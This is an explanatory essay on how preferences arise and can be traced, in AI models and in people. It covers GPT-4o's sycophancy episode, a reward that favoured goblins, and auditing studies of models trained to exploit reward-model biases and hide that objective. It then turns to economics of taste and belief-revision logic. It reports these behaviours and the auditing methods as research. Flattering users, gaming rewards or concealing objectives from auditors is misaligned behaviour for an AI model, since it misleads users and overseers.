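On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it blamed a combination of changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

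An invented example shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If user feedback gets a quarter of the weight, the candid answer still leads:

0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

If a second change moves another quarter of the weight to signals with the same bias, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. Either change alone would have been safe, so neither is the sole cause.

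The strongest evidence in OpenAI's account is that the earlier version of GPT-4o gave more balanced answers. This traces the sycophancy to the update, but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and gave no results for a model with only one of the changes, or with all but one. It said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

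With three suspected changes, a crossed design would need eight models, including one with no changes and one with all three. OpenAI says it tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had some of these models. But its checks before release didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its behavioural tests and its trials with a small number of users generally looked good, though some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Running a sycophancy test on the separate versions afterwards could have shown whether any one change was enough to make the model sycophantic.

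The word "check" also matters because, if the main reward had been restraining sycophancy, some of the tendency was already there and the update released it. This would fit Huang and Cai's finding that most of the model lineages they studied were sycophantic before post-training. The thumbs-up reward might then explain the increase in sycophancy but not why GPT-4o was already inclined to flatter people.

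### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A year later, OpenAI published a much better-supported explanation of a sillier preference. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first useful clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would not have produced this pattern.

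OpenAI then examined the rewards by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers containing either word. The GPT-4o account lacks this kind of evidence. It could have included a comparison of how user feedback scored candid and flattering answers to the same question.

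The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it didn't immediately explain why goblins appeared elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It also found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some answers written during RL could have become training examples, which would have made the model mention goblins even more often.

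There is strong evidence that a reward favoured goblins. It is less certain that the habit spread from there to other responses, because goblin mentions could have risen in both places for a shared reason. Mentions fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this was partly because the instructions that encouraged them were gone. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which supports the idea that the habit had spread through training. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. Comparing a model trained with these changes to an otherwise identical one trained without them would provide the missing evidence.

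### An audit where the researchers knew the answer

Nobody can be sure how often such investigations reach the right conclusion, because the true origin is usually unknown. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem with an auditing game, in which they trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model acquired the objective. The model first trained on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its seemingly unrelated odd habits all came from one preference for whatever reward models score highly.

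In the replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers left five of the biases out of the second stage, so no example there showed the model exploiting them. The model still exploited those five more after that stage than before it. Its knowledge of them must have come from the documents, since nothing else in the experiment mentioned them, while the second stage made it more inclined to act on that knowledge. Few investigations of commercial models can separate two sources this clearly.

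Questioning the finished model revealed very little. Before the researchers trained it to conceal its objective, it would explain that reward models liked film recommendations. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues learned more from its internal activity. They found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that appeared both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the original documents. This connects the behaviour to its source, although the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

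Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that played the same game on the original model. They could chat with it, examine its internal activity and search its training data by meaning. A single investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic found that reading internal activity and searching the training data were key to winning.

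The search had an unusual advantage because the training data included documents that explicitly described the biases. An investigator who noticed that the model kept recommending films could search for that habit and find a document explaining it. Real training data may not include such documents. OpenAI's search found goblins in its training examples, but the examples contained no text explaining that a reward had favoured them. Anthropic also developed and tested its investigators on the same game, so they may do worse elsewhere.

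Planted preferences can also be easier to find because of the training used to plant them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They let an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model. With the best tool, which collected the model's continuations of many different texts, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. An unwanted preference that a commercial model picked up from rewards or example answers may be closer to these harder cases.

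## Inferring origins from choices alone

Economists who want to know where a person's preferences came from usually have a record of choices, such as shopping receipts or survey answers, and a few facts about the person's life, such as a birthplace and the year of a move. They can't compare checkpoints or rerun the person's life, so they try to use this evidence to separate tastes that people inherited or formed early from the effects of later experience. Some economists would object that there is little to separate, because tastes hardly change.

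### Do tastes change at all?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When behaviour changes, they want economists to look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit prices.

One of their examples is music. On their account, what a listener ultimately wants is the appreciation of music, which he has to produce for himself:

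M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time he spends listening and S is his skill as a listener, which grows with past listening. As S rises, he gets more appreciation from an hour of music. He consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less time, although he values it exactly as he did before.

With heroin, by contrast, past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so euphoria costs more and the user gets less of it. If his demand for euphoria falls only a little as the cost rises, he will inject more heroin while enjoying it less. Stigler and Becker explain many ordinary habits by the cost of finding something better. The restaurant owner from the earlier example might keep ordering from supplier A because comparing suppliers takes time.

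Other economists allow tastes themselves to change. In Robert Pollak's 1970 model of habit formation, each good has a necessary amount that depends on how much the person consumed in the past, and only consumption above that amount adds to satisfaction. Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and personalities as well as distributing goods. In a 2021 theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, people partly choose their preferences by adopting worldviews, which affect how they judge their experiences. A preference acquired late in life could then stem from an earlier one that made it seem worth adopting.

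An invented listener shows how hard it is to settle the dispute from choices. He has ten free hours a week, and his weekly listening rises from 2 hours to 3.75 over four years. In a habit model, he chooses t to maximise

log(t − b) + 4 × log(10 − t)

where b, the necessary amount, starts at zero and is then 0.625 times his listening in the previous year. In a skill model, he maximises

√(S × t) + √(10 − t)

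and this formula never changes, but S grows. (The skill model here leaves out any extra listening he does now in order to enjoy music more later.)

| Year | Hours of music | Habit model: necessary hours (b) | Skill model: skill compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 2.19 | 2.40 |

Both models reproduce his listening exactly. Nobody has measured b or S, so each side can fill in whatever numbers it needs.

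A change in his circumstances could distinguish these two models. If a new job had left him only five free hours in year 4, the habit model would predict 2.75 hours of music and the skill model about 1.9. But if he then listened for 2.75 hours, a defender of fixed tastes could replace the skill model with another formula that includes skill. This kind of test can therefore rule out particular models, but not the general claim that tastes are fixed. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis has no direct proof, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains.

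Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later described a person's past experiences and social influences as two stocks of capital. A formula that includes these stocks can stay fixed while the person's choices change completely. Much of the disagreement with Pollak is then about words, since on either account experience made the listener more likely to choose music.

### Two explanations for the same repeat purchases

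It is harder to show that experience changed anything. A household that bought coffee brand A last month is more likely than its neighbours to buy A this month. Perhaps it has always liked A more, or perhaps buying A made it more likely to buy A again. In 1981 James Heckman analysed this problem for data on employment, calling lasting differences between people heterogeneity and the effect of past choices state dependence. A common model includes both. Household i buys A when

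αᵢ + γ × (1 if it bought A last time, otherwise 0) + effect of prices + chance > 0

αᵢ is the household's lasting taste for A, and γ is the effect of its last purchase. An economist who wrongly assumes that αᵢ is the same for every household will attribute differences in taste to γ and find habits even where there are none.

Sometimes even a perfect record of purchases can't show whether a preference came from original values or later experience. Suppose every household in one town has a fixed probability p of buying A each month, and p is spread evenly across households between 0 and 1. The average of p is 1/2, so half of the households buy A in the first month. The average of p² is 1/3, so a third buy A in both of the first two months. Therefore, of the households that buy A in the first month, two thirds (1/3 divided by 1/2) buy it again in the second.

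In a second town, all the households start out identical. Each one's probability of buying A is

(number of times it has bought A + 1) / (number of purchases so far + 2)

which is 1/2 in the first month. After one purchase of A it is 2/3, so the repeat rate is the same as in the first town. The share of households that buy A three times running is also the same, at 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is the average of p³ in the first town. In fact every possible sequence of purchases is equally common in both towns, however long the record. Yet past purchases have no effect at all in the first town, and in the second they produce all the differences between households.

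The economist needs something that changes a household's purchases for reasons unrelated to its tastes. Suppose a shop gives randomly chosen households a free packet of A instead of their first purchase. The next month, half of them buy A in the first town and two thirds in the second. The households must be chosen at random because if the shop gave the packets to A's most loyal customers, they would buy more of it the next month in either town.

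Other kinds of habit show up more clearly in choices. If only the last purchase affects the next one, a household will buy A in runs more often than it would with a fixed taste. But a taste that drifted for some other reason would also produce runs. Most records also start in the middle of a household's life, so the first purchase in the data already reflects a mixture of taste and habit that the economist can't see.

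### Shoppers who move

Much like the free packet, a move to another region suddenly changes which brands are cheap and easy to find but leaves the shopper's past as it was. In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined data on American households' purchases with information about where they had lived. They compared migrants with lifelong residents of the same place, who faced the same product selection, prices and advertising.

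When a shopper moved, about 60% of the gap between the old region and the new one closed immediately. The rest closed so slowly that half of it remained after 20 years. For example, if a brand has 60% of the market where a woman grew up and 30% where she now lives, her probability of buying it would drop immediately to about 42% and still be at least 36% twenty years later. Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded from the part that didn't close immediately that brand preferences formed by past experience explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

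Migrants are not a random sample. Some may have shared the tastes of their new region before they moved, which would make the immediate change look larger than it was and the lasting part look smaller. The error could go the other way if migrants keep unusually strong ties to home, for instance by shopping with relatives who still prefer the old brands. Comparing people who made the same move at different ages, or different numbers of years ago, helps with both problems, because any explanation based only on migrants' traits must also account for the slow decline.

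The study holds current prices and availability constant, but it can't show whether past experience gave the shoppers skill with a brand or a taste for it. A cook who has used one brand of flour for thirty years may know exactly how it behaves, which Stigler and Becker would call skill. If she has used one brand of mustard for that long, it seems more natural to say that she likes the taste she grew up with.

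### What travels with a family

Preferences can also reach people who never lived in the place where those preferences formed. In a 2009 study, Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 census to examine women born in the United States to immigrant fathers. They predicted the daughters' work and fertility from the share of women who worked in the father's country of birth in 1950 and the number of children women had there. The daughters lived under American wages, taxes and laws, so conditions in the ancestral country could not affect them directly, but its beliefs and preferences could if their parents had passed them on.

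Both figures predicted the daughters' choices. Women whose fathers came from countries where more women worked tended to work more, and women with ancestry in high-fertility countries tended to have more children.

But families pass on more than attitudes. An immigrant father may also give his daughter less money or a worse education, and either could affect whether she works. Fernández and Fogli therefore controlled for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics, and argued that unmeasured differences in skill were unlikely to explain the results. They also found stronger effects in groups that tended to live in the same neighbourhoods, which suggests that neighbours helped sustain the preferences. So the study is good evidence that a culture can outlast the conditions it developed in, but weaker evidence about whether daughters acquired it at home.

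In a study that begins when a woman is thirty, what she learned from her parents is part of her starting state, though it would count as experience in a study that began at her birth.

### East and West Germans after reunification

Unlike migrants, who choose to leave, few Germans chose which side of the border they were on in 1945. The two halves of the country had very different governments until 1990 and the same one afterwards. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should provide financial security for people who are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care, or supporting families. They counted the answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision.

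East Germans supported it considerably more, even after controls for income, education, employment and other characteristics. The gap was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism, and it narrowed between the two surveys. In a 2006 version of the paper, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate. They attributed about two thirds of the convergence to people changing their minds and a third to younger generations replacing older ones.

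About 3 million people, out of a peak population of 19.1 million, left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who left were those who disliked state provision, the East could have ended up more favourable to it without communism changing anyone's mind.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between East and West the leavers could explain. Suppose half the people on each side supported state provision at first, and all 3 million leavers opposed it. Their move would raise support to 59% in the East and lower it to 47% in the West, which had about 50 million people. That 12-point gap is smaller than the actual gap in 1997, which was between 15 and 18 points, depending on the question. The leavers also can't all have had the same view, since many went to join relatives or to earn more. If 60% of them had opposed state provision, the gap would have been only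 about 2 points.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln replied differently. They argued that if the gap came only from who had left, each East German's views should have stayed as far from the West's as before. Instead, individuals' views converged.

Later data make that reply less convincing. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added a 2017 survey and found that convergence had slowed sharply. The gap on support for the sick had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. Most of the convergence came from younger people replacing older ones. On support for the unemployed, the gap shrank by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the full sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered all three surveys.

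So the same individuals changed between 1997 and 2002, and then largely stopped. Selective migration can't explain the part of the gap that closed as people changed their minds, but it could explain the part that remains, since it predicts a lasting difference. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar also point to the larger gap among people who lived longer under communism. That doesn't fully rule out selection, because those who were adults in the 1950s could also decide to leave. The generation born between 1946 and 1960 is a better test, because its members were at most 15 when the wall went up. Their gap was still larger than the youngest group's on all five questions. But their parents had decided whether to stay, and may have passed on their views.

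In 2020, Sascha Becker and colleagues documented differences between the two regions that predated the division, so part of the gap may be older than communism. Another part may have emerged after reunification, because the first survey took place seven years later, when many East Germans had lived through mass unemployment. Controlling for regional unemployment reduced the estimated effect of having lived in the East by roughly a quarter to a third.

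Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar also studied about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived in a divided Germany. Those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to support state provision on two of the five questions. Being born in an eastern state made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the parents. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests a preference one generation learned from experience can become part of the next generation's starting state.

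### Bad years in the stock market

People who lived through the Great Depression have a reputation for avoiding financial risk for the rest of their lives. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested whether this happens more generally, using American household surveys from 1960 to 2007. They calculated an average of the stock returns in each person's lifetime, in which the return from k years ago has the weight

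(age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ

where the sum runs over every year of the person's life, from j = 1 to j = age − 1. If λ is zero, every year counts equally. If it is positive, recent years count more. They estimated λ from the data instead of assuming a value.

Take a woman of 40 and set λ to 1.5, which is close to their estimates. Last year's return gets a weight of 39^1.5 / 3,922, or 6.2%. The return from the year she was 10 gets 10^1.5 / 3,922, or 0.8%. Altogether the years before she turned 20 have a weight of 17%, and the years since have 83%. If stocks returned 8% a year in the early period and 2% in the later one, her experienced return is

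0.17 × 8% + 0.83 × 2% = 3.0%

Someone who lived through the same two periods in the opposite order would have an experienced return of 7.0%, although the two people's simple averages are almost the same.

People who had experienced low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, and those who did own them put less of their money into them. Age alone can't explain this, because the researchers controlled for it. They also controlled for the survey year, which removes anything that affected everyone at once. The remaining differences are between age groups, and they change as the groups' experiences change. For example, the young should be more cautious than the old after a bad decade and bolder after a good one.

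The results still leave open whether bad years change how much people dislike risk or only what they expect from stocks, a distinction that Nagel drew in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). A standard formula for investors makes the problem plain:

share of savings in stocks = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance)

An investor puts half of her savings into stocks when she expects an extra return of 6%, her risk aversion is 3 and the variance is 0.04. Suppose that after a crash she puts in a quarter. She may now expect an extra return of only 3%, or her risk aversion may have doubled to 6, and her portfolio would be the same in both cases.

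Some findings in *Depression Babies* suggest that experience changed people's beliefs. People who had experienced low returns were also more pessimistic about future returns. Those who had experienced low bond returns were less likely to own bonds, which looks more like a lesson about bonds than a general dislike of risk. The lower stated willingness to take risks seems to reflect a change in taste, but someone who expects stocks to do badly might give the same answer.

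*Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Nagel, 2026) reviews research that explains such patterns through beliefs. In these models, people learn roughly as Bayes' rule requires but give extra weight to what happened in their own lifetimes. If that is right, the study's most famous result reflects investors' beliefs about returns rather than their attitudes to risk. Showing a cautious investor a century of stock returns should then make her more willing to take risks. It should have much less effect if she had instead come to dislike risk more.

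The effect of later experience can depend on the starting point, as it did in the crossed experiments on models. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that economic growth during a person's lifetime predicted whether people raised in West Germany owned stocks, but found no such pattern among people raised in the communist East. They connect the difference with political education. Alternatively, growth in a planned economy may have taught people nothing about shares, since there were none to buy.

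Asking people what they expect can help separate beliefs from tastes, but their answers can be unstable. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, prompted Dutch survey respondents to recall personal adversities, which changed what they said about the future of the economy. A belief reported in a survey may therefore differ from the one that guided an investment months earlier. Gambles with stated odds avoid some of this difficulty. If people who lived through bad markets also turn down more bets on a fair coin, pessimism about the stock market is unlikely to be the reason.

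## Keeping a record of reasons: the logic of belief and preference revision

Economists have to infer where preferences came from because shoppers and investors rarely write down their reasons. A computer program can record the rules and facts behind each of its conclusions. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have argued about what such a record should contain and whether it is worth keeping. They worked mainly on beliefs, but much of what they found also applies to preferences that follow from rules.

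### Giving up a belief

Gärdenfors (1992) begins *Belief Revision* with a small database containing the sentences "all European swans are white", "the bird in the trap is a swan", "the bird comes from Sweden" and "Sweden is part of Europe". Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four sentences must be removed, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

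The standard theory of such changes is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from the others. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that now follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as many other sentences as necessary to stop p from following. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent. It combines the other two operations:

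K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ¬p means "not p". To accept that the bird is black, the agent first gives up the belief that it isn't, then adds the new fact.

The guiding idea is minimal change. Information takes effort to acquire, so the agent should lose as little of it as possible. To contract K by p in AGM, the agent takes the largest parts of K that don't imply p, selects the best of them and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. One way to select the best parts is by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry. A law of nature usually ranks above a single observation because it explains more.

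### What a belief set leaves out

Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". Nobody holds the second belief for its own sake, but a belief set contains both without recording which came from which. A belief base keeps the difference by listing only the beliefs that the agent holds independently, and the agent derives the rest from those.

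The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows why this matters with an example. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. The same conclusions follow from both pairs of basic beliefs, so the two men's belief sets are identical. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

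A theory without bases can produce the same result by giving Abe and Bob different rules for choosing which beliefs to keep. The information about where Bob's belief came from is then in those rules, so an investigator who has only a list of his beliefs can't find it.

The lack of markers also causes trouble when an agent gives up a belief and later gets it back. AGM's recovery postulate requires that removing p and then adding it again restores every original belief:

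K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The recovery postulate seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again. But suppose a man reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells him that she had a child. According to the postulate, he should believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only evidence that she had both was the novel.

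The problem comes from a derived belief in his original belief set, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having had a son. This conditional doesn't imply that she had a child, so AGM keeps it during the contraction. When he later believes again that she had a child, the conditional implies that she had a son. If he had started with a belief base containing only the two sentences from the book, the conditional would have disappeared along with them.

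Logicians have tried to contract belief sets without recovery. The most plausible attempt, severe withdrawal, links beliefs that have nothing to do with each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of these beliefs is one she can't give up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a revision from July 2026, still lists finding a plausible alternative as an open problem. A belief base seems better for tracing origins.

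### Must an agent remember its reasons?

On the foundations view, an agent should hold a derived belief only as long as it has a good reason for the belief, so the agent needs to keep track of its reasons. On the coherence view, a belief's history doesn't matter if the belief fits with the agent's other beliefs.

In *The dynamics of belief systems*, Gärdenfors (1992, first published 1990) accepts that reasons sometimes fail, as when a scientist discovers that a measuring instrument was faulty and has to give up the beliefs based on it. But he thinks this happens too rarely to justify keeping a record of the reasons for every belief, a practice he calls "intellectually extremely costly". He also points out that people seldom remember their reasons, and that in experiments they often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

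Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, replies that a useful program doesn't have to imitate human memory. He also objects that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two approaches need. When every reason records only that some beliefs support another, updating after a change takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Updating by entrenchment can take time that grows exponentially. But updating with recorded reasons can be equally slow when some reasons depend on the absence of a belief, so keeping records isn't always faster.

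Gärdenfors hoped to avoid keeping a record of reasons by recovering them from the entrenchment ranking. Suppose Oscar wears his hat when it rains. On a definition Gärdenfors took from Wolfgang Spohn, the rain is a reason for believing that Oscar is wearing his hat if giving up the belief that it is raining would also mean giving up the belief about the hat.

Doyle points out that this works only when a belief has a single reason. Suppose Oscar also wears his hat at funerals, and today there is both rain and a funeral. Giving up either the belief about the rain or the belief about the funeral leaves the belief about the hat in place, so neither would count as a reason for it. The same problem, overdetermination, made a model's neutral stance in World A seem to come from neither pretraining nor fine-tuning.

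The coherence view also faces a difficulty of its own. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set. It suggests that coherence matters only among beliefs that aren't derived from others. If so, even someone who cares only about coherence has to know which beliefs are derived.

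The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Doyle notes that a program can give every belief a standing reason of the form "nobody has challenged this". It would then keep its old beliefs, as the coherence view recommends, while still recording why it holds them. For an investigator, the value of such a record depends on whether someone will later need to know what relied on a faulty source. If a developer may have to withdraw a rule or a dataset, the record could be worth keeping even if the agent never consults it.

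### Two reasons for sharing a calendar

In 1979 Doyle described a program that keeps such records, called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside the program that does the reasoning. Each reason lists the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent, and the conclusion. For example, an assistant might share a calendar with Ana if "Ana is on the team" is present and "Ana is on leave" is absent.

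The system accepts a conclusion only if a chain of reasons leads back to its starting premises without going in a circle. It therefore rejects two beliefs whose only support is each other. When a reason is removed, the system works out which conclusions still have support.

Doyle's system represents one state of belief at a time, so finding out what would happen without a rule means removing the rule and updating the beliefs. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) instead gave each conclusion a label, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient to support it. The calendar example shows how this works with four assumptions.

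| Assumption | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Do as the user asks | Seed rule |
| B | The user asked the assistant to share the calendar with Ana | Later event |
| C | Ana joined the team | Later event |
| D | Share calendars within the team | Seed rule |

"Share the calendar with Ana" follows from A and B together, and also from C and D together. Its label is therefore

{A, B}, {C, D}

and the conclusion holds whenever every assumption in at least one of these sets holds. An investigator can read the effect of any removal directly from the label.

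| Removed | Left | Does the assistant still share? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one assumption | At least one complete set | Yes |
| A and B | C, D | Yes |
| C and D | A, B | Yes |
| A and D, both seed rules | B, C | No |
| B and C, both events | A, D | No |
| A and C | B, D | No |
| B and D | A, C | No |

Removing any one assumption leaves the preference in place, but removing both seed rules ends it, as does removing both events. Each set in the label contains one rule and one event, so neither the seed values nor later experience could have produced the preference alone. The Shapley value would give each assumption a quarter of the credit, so the seed and experience would each get half. The label is more useful than these fractions to a developer who wants to stop the sharing, because it shows which combinations of assumptions to remove.

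The system also combines labels to form the labels of further conclusions. Suppose the assistant should plan around Ana's meetings if it shares the calendar with her and she works regularly with the user. It can infer that they work together from her joining the team (C) or from a weekly call in the calendar (E). Combining each set in one label with each set in the other gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, E}, {C, D} and {C, D, E}. The system drops {C, D, E} because {C, D} is enough. It also drops any set it has found to be contradictory.

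However, de Kleer notes that labels don't depend on the order in which the system received its information, so a label can't show which reasons the assistant had at an earlier time. If the user asked on Monday and Ana joined the team on Wednesday, only {A, B} can explain why the assistant shared the calendar on Monday, but by Thursday the label contains both sets. The record has to include dates to explain past decisions as well as present preferences.

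### From beliefs to preferences

These methods have always applied to more than beliefs. Doyle's system could store desires and rules, and AGM grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson adapted the approach to preferences by replacing ordinary sentences with comparisons such as "x is at least as good as y". In his model an agent can acquire a preference, lose one, start considering a new option or stop considering an old one.

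Acquiring a preference raises the same problem as the black swan. Suppose a diner prefers salmon to trout and trout to cod, and therefore salmon to cod. She then comes to prefer cod to salmon. Of the three consistent rankings that put cod above salmon, minimal change rules out cod > trout > salmon, which reverses all three of her original comparisons. But cod > salmon > trout and trout > cod > salmon each reverse two, so minimal change doesn't favor either. *An axiomatic approach to revising preferences* describes one type of revision that relies on a ranking of the original comparisons. If the diner was surer about preferring salmon to trout than trout to cod, her new ranking should be cod > salmon > trout.

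The fish example treats the new preference as given and doesn't explain why the diner acquired it. In a 2013 theory, Franz Dietrich and Christian List trace preferences to the properties of the options that motivate the agent. Let M(x) be the set of motivating properties that option x has. Then

the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y)

in a fixed ranking of sets of properties. They derive this from two main conditions. The agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties, and a property that starts to motivate the agent doesn't affect its preference between two options that both lack it.

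For example, sharing the calendar saves Ana time but reveals the user's private appointments, while not sharing it does neither. Suppose the assistant ranks saving time alone above neither property, and neither above both. If only time motivates it, it will share. If a complaint makes privacy matter to it as well, it will stop sharing, although the ranking has not changed. Here the ranking could belong to the seed, and experience could determine which properties count. But as with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, an observer who sees only the change in behaviour may not be able to tell whether the ranking changed too.

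A record of reasons also shows whether a belief or a basic preference has changed. Suppose the assistant shared the calendar with Ana only because of C and D, and has now stopped. It may have learned that Ana never joined the team, or the developer may have withdrawn the rule about sharing within the team. The developer can check the record to see which happened. Without a record, she could tell the assistant that Ben has joined the team and see whether it shares the calendar with him. If it does, the rule is still in force and only the belief about Ana changed.

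### Reconstructing where an agent started

Such tests can sometimes reveal part of an agent's starting state even if it kept no record. A list of its present beliefs isn't enough to do this, as the case of Abe and Bob shows. In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, Rott (1999) wanted a theory of belief change that was sensitive to the history of earlier changes, and suggested representing a belief state by how it responds to sequences of inputs.

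In 2008 Richard Booth and Alexander Nittka studied the reverse problem, in which an observer tries to infer what an agent was like at the beginning. The observer knows some of what the agent heard, and some of what it did and didn't believe after each piece of information.

Their answer assumes an agent with core beliefs that it never gives up and a list of other information in the order it arrived, beginning with whatever the agent held at the start. To work out its current beliefs, the agent starts with the core and goes through the list from newest to oldest. It accepts each item that is consistent with what it has accepted so far and skips the rest.

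Suppose an observer tells such an assistant that Ana is on the team, and it concludes that it should share the calendar with her. The observer then says that Ana isn't on the team, and the assistant drops the conclusion. It can't have started with the plain belief "share the calendar with Ana", because the correction doesn't contradict that belief and the assistant would have kept it. Starting with the belief "if Ana is on the team, share the calendar with her" explains why it drew the conclusion and later dropped it.

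Other starting points would also explain them. For example, the assistant may have begun with "share the calendar with Ana if and only if she is on the team", a rule like Bob's belief about Ms Smith. To find out, the observer has to check whether the assistant now believes it should not share the calendar or merely has no view.

It is also unclear whether the rule is a core belief. The observer could test this by telling the assistant that Ana is on the team but that it should not share the calendar with her. The assistant will reject the statement if the rule is part of the core, but will accept it and skip the rule if the rule was only the oldest item on the list.

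When several explanations fit, Booth and Nittka choose one with the weakest possible core beliefs. They prove that the core beliefs in every other explanation imply these. An observer can therefore work out the minimum that the agent must firmly believe, but usually not its whole starting state. Even that minimum depends on the agent revising its beliefs the way Booth and Nittka assume, and nobody has shown that a language model does.

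### An AI that checks where its goals came from

Seed values have causes too. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would regard its goals as the result of what its programmers intended and did. If it found that an error in that process had affected a goal, it would correct the goal instead of defending it. He called this causal validity semantics.

De Kleer's labels can illustrate the idea. So far, rule D in the calendar example has not depended on any other assumption. Suppose it now depends on two: the makers wanted the assistant to share calendars within the team (F), and they wrote the rule correctly (G). The label for sharing with Ana then becomes {A, B}, {C, F, G}.

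Then the assistant learns that its makers meant to share only the times when people are busy, and that someone left those words out by mistake. G is false, so the rule loses its support and the assistant should adopt the one they intended. An agent that treated D as a basic goal might understand how the mistake happened and still have no reason to change.

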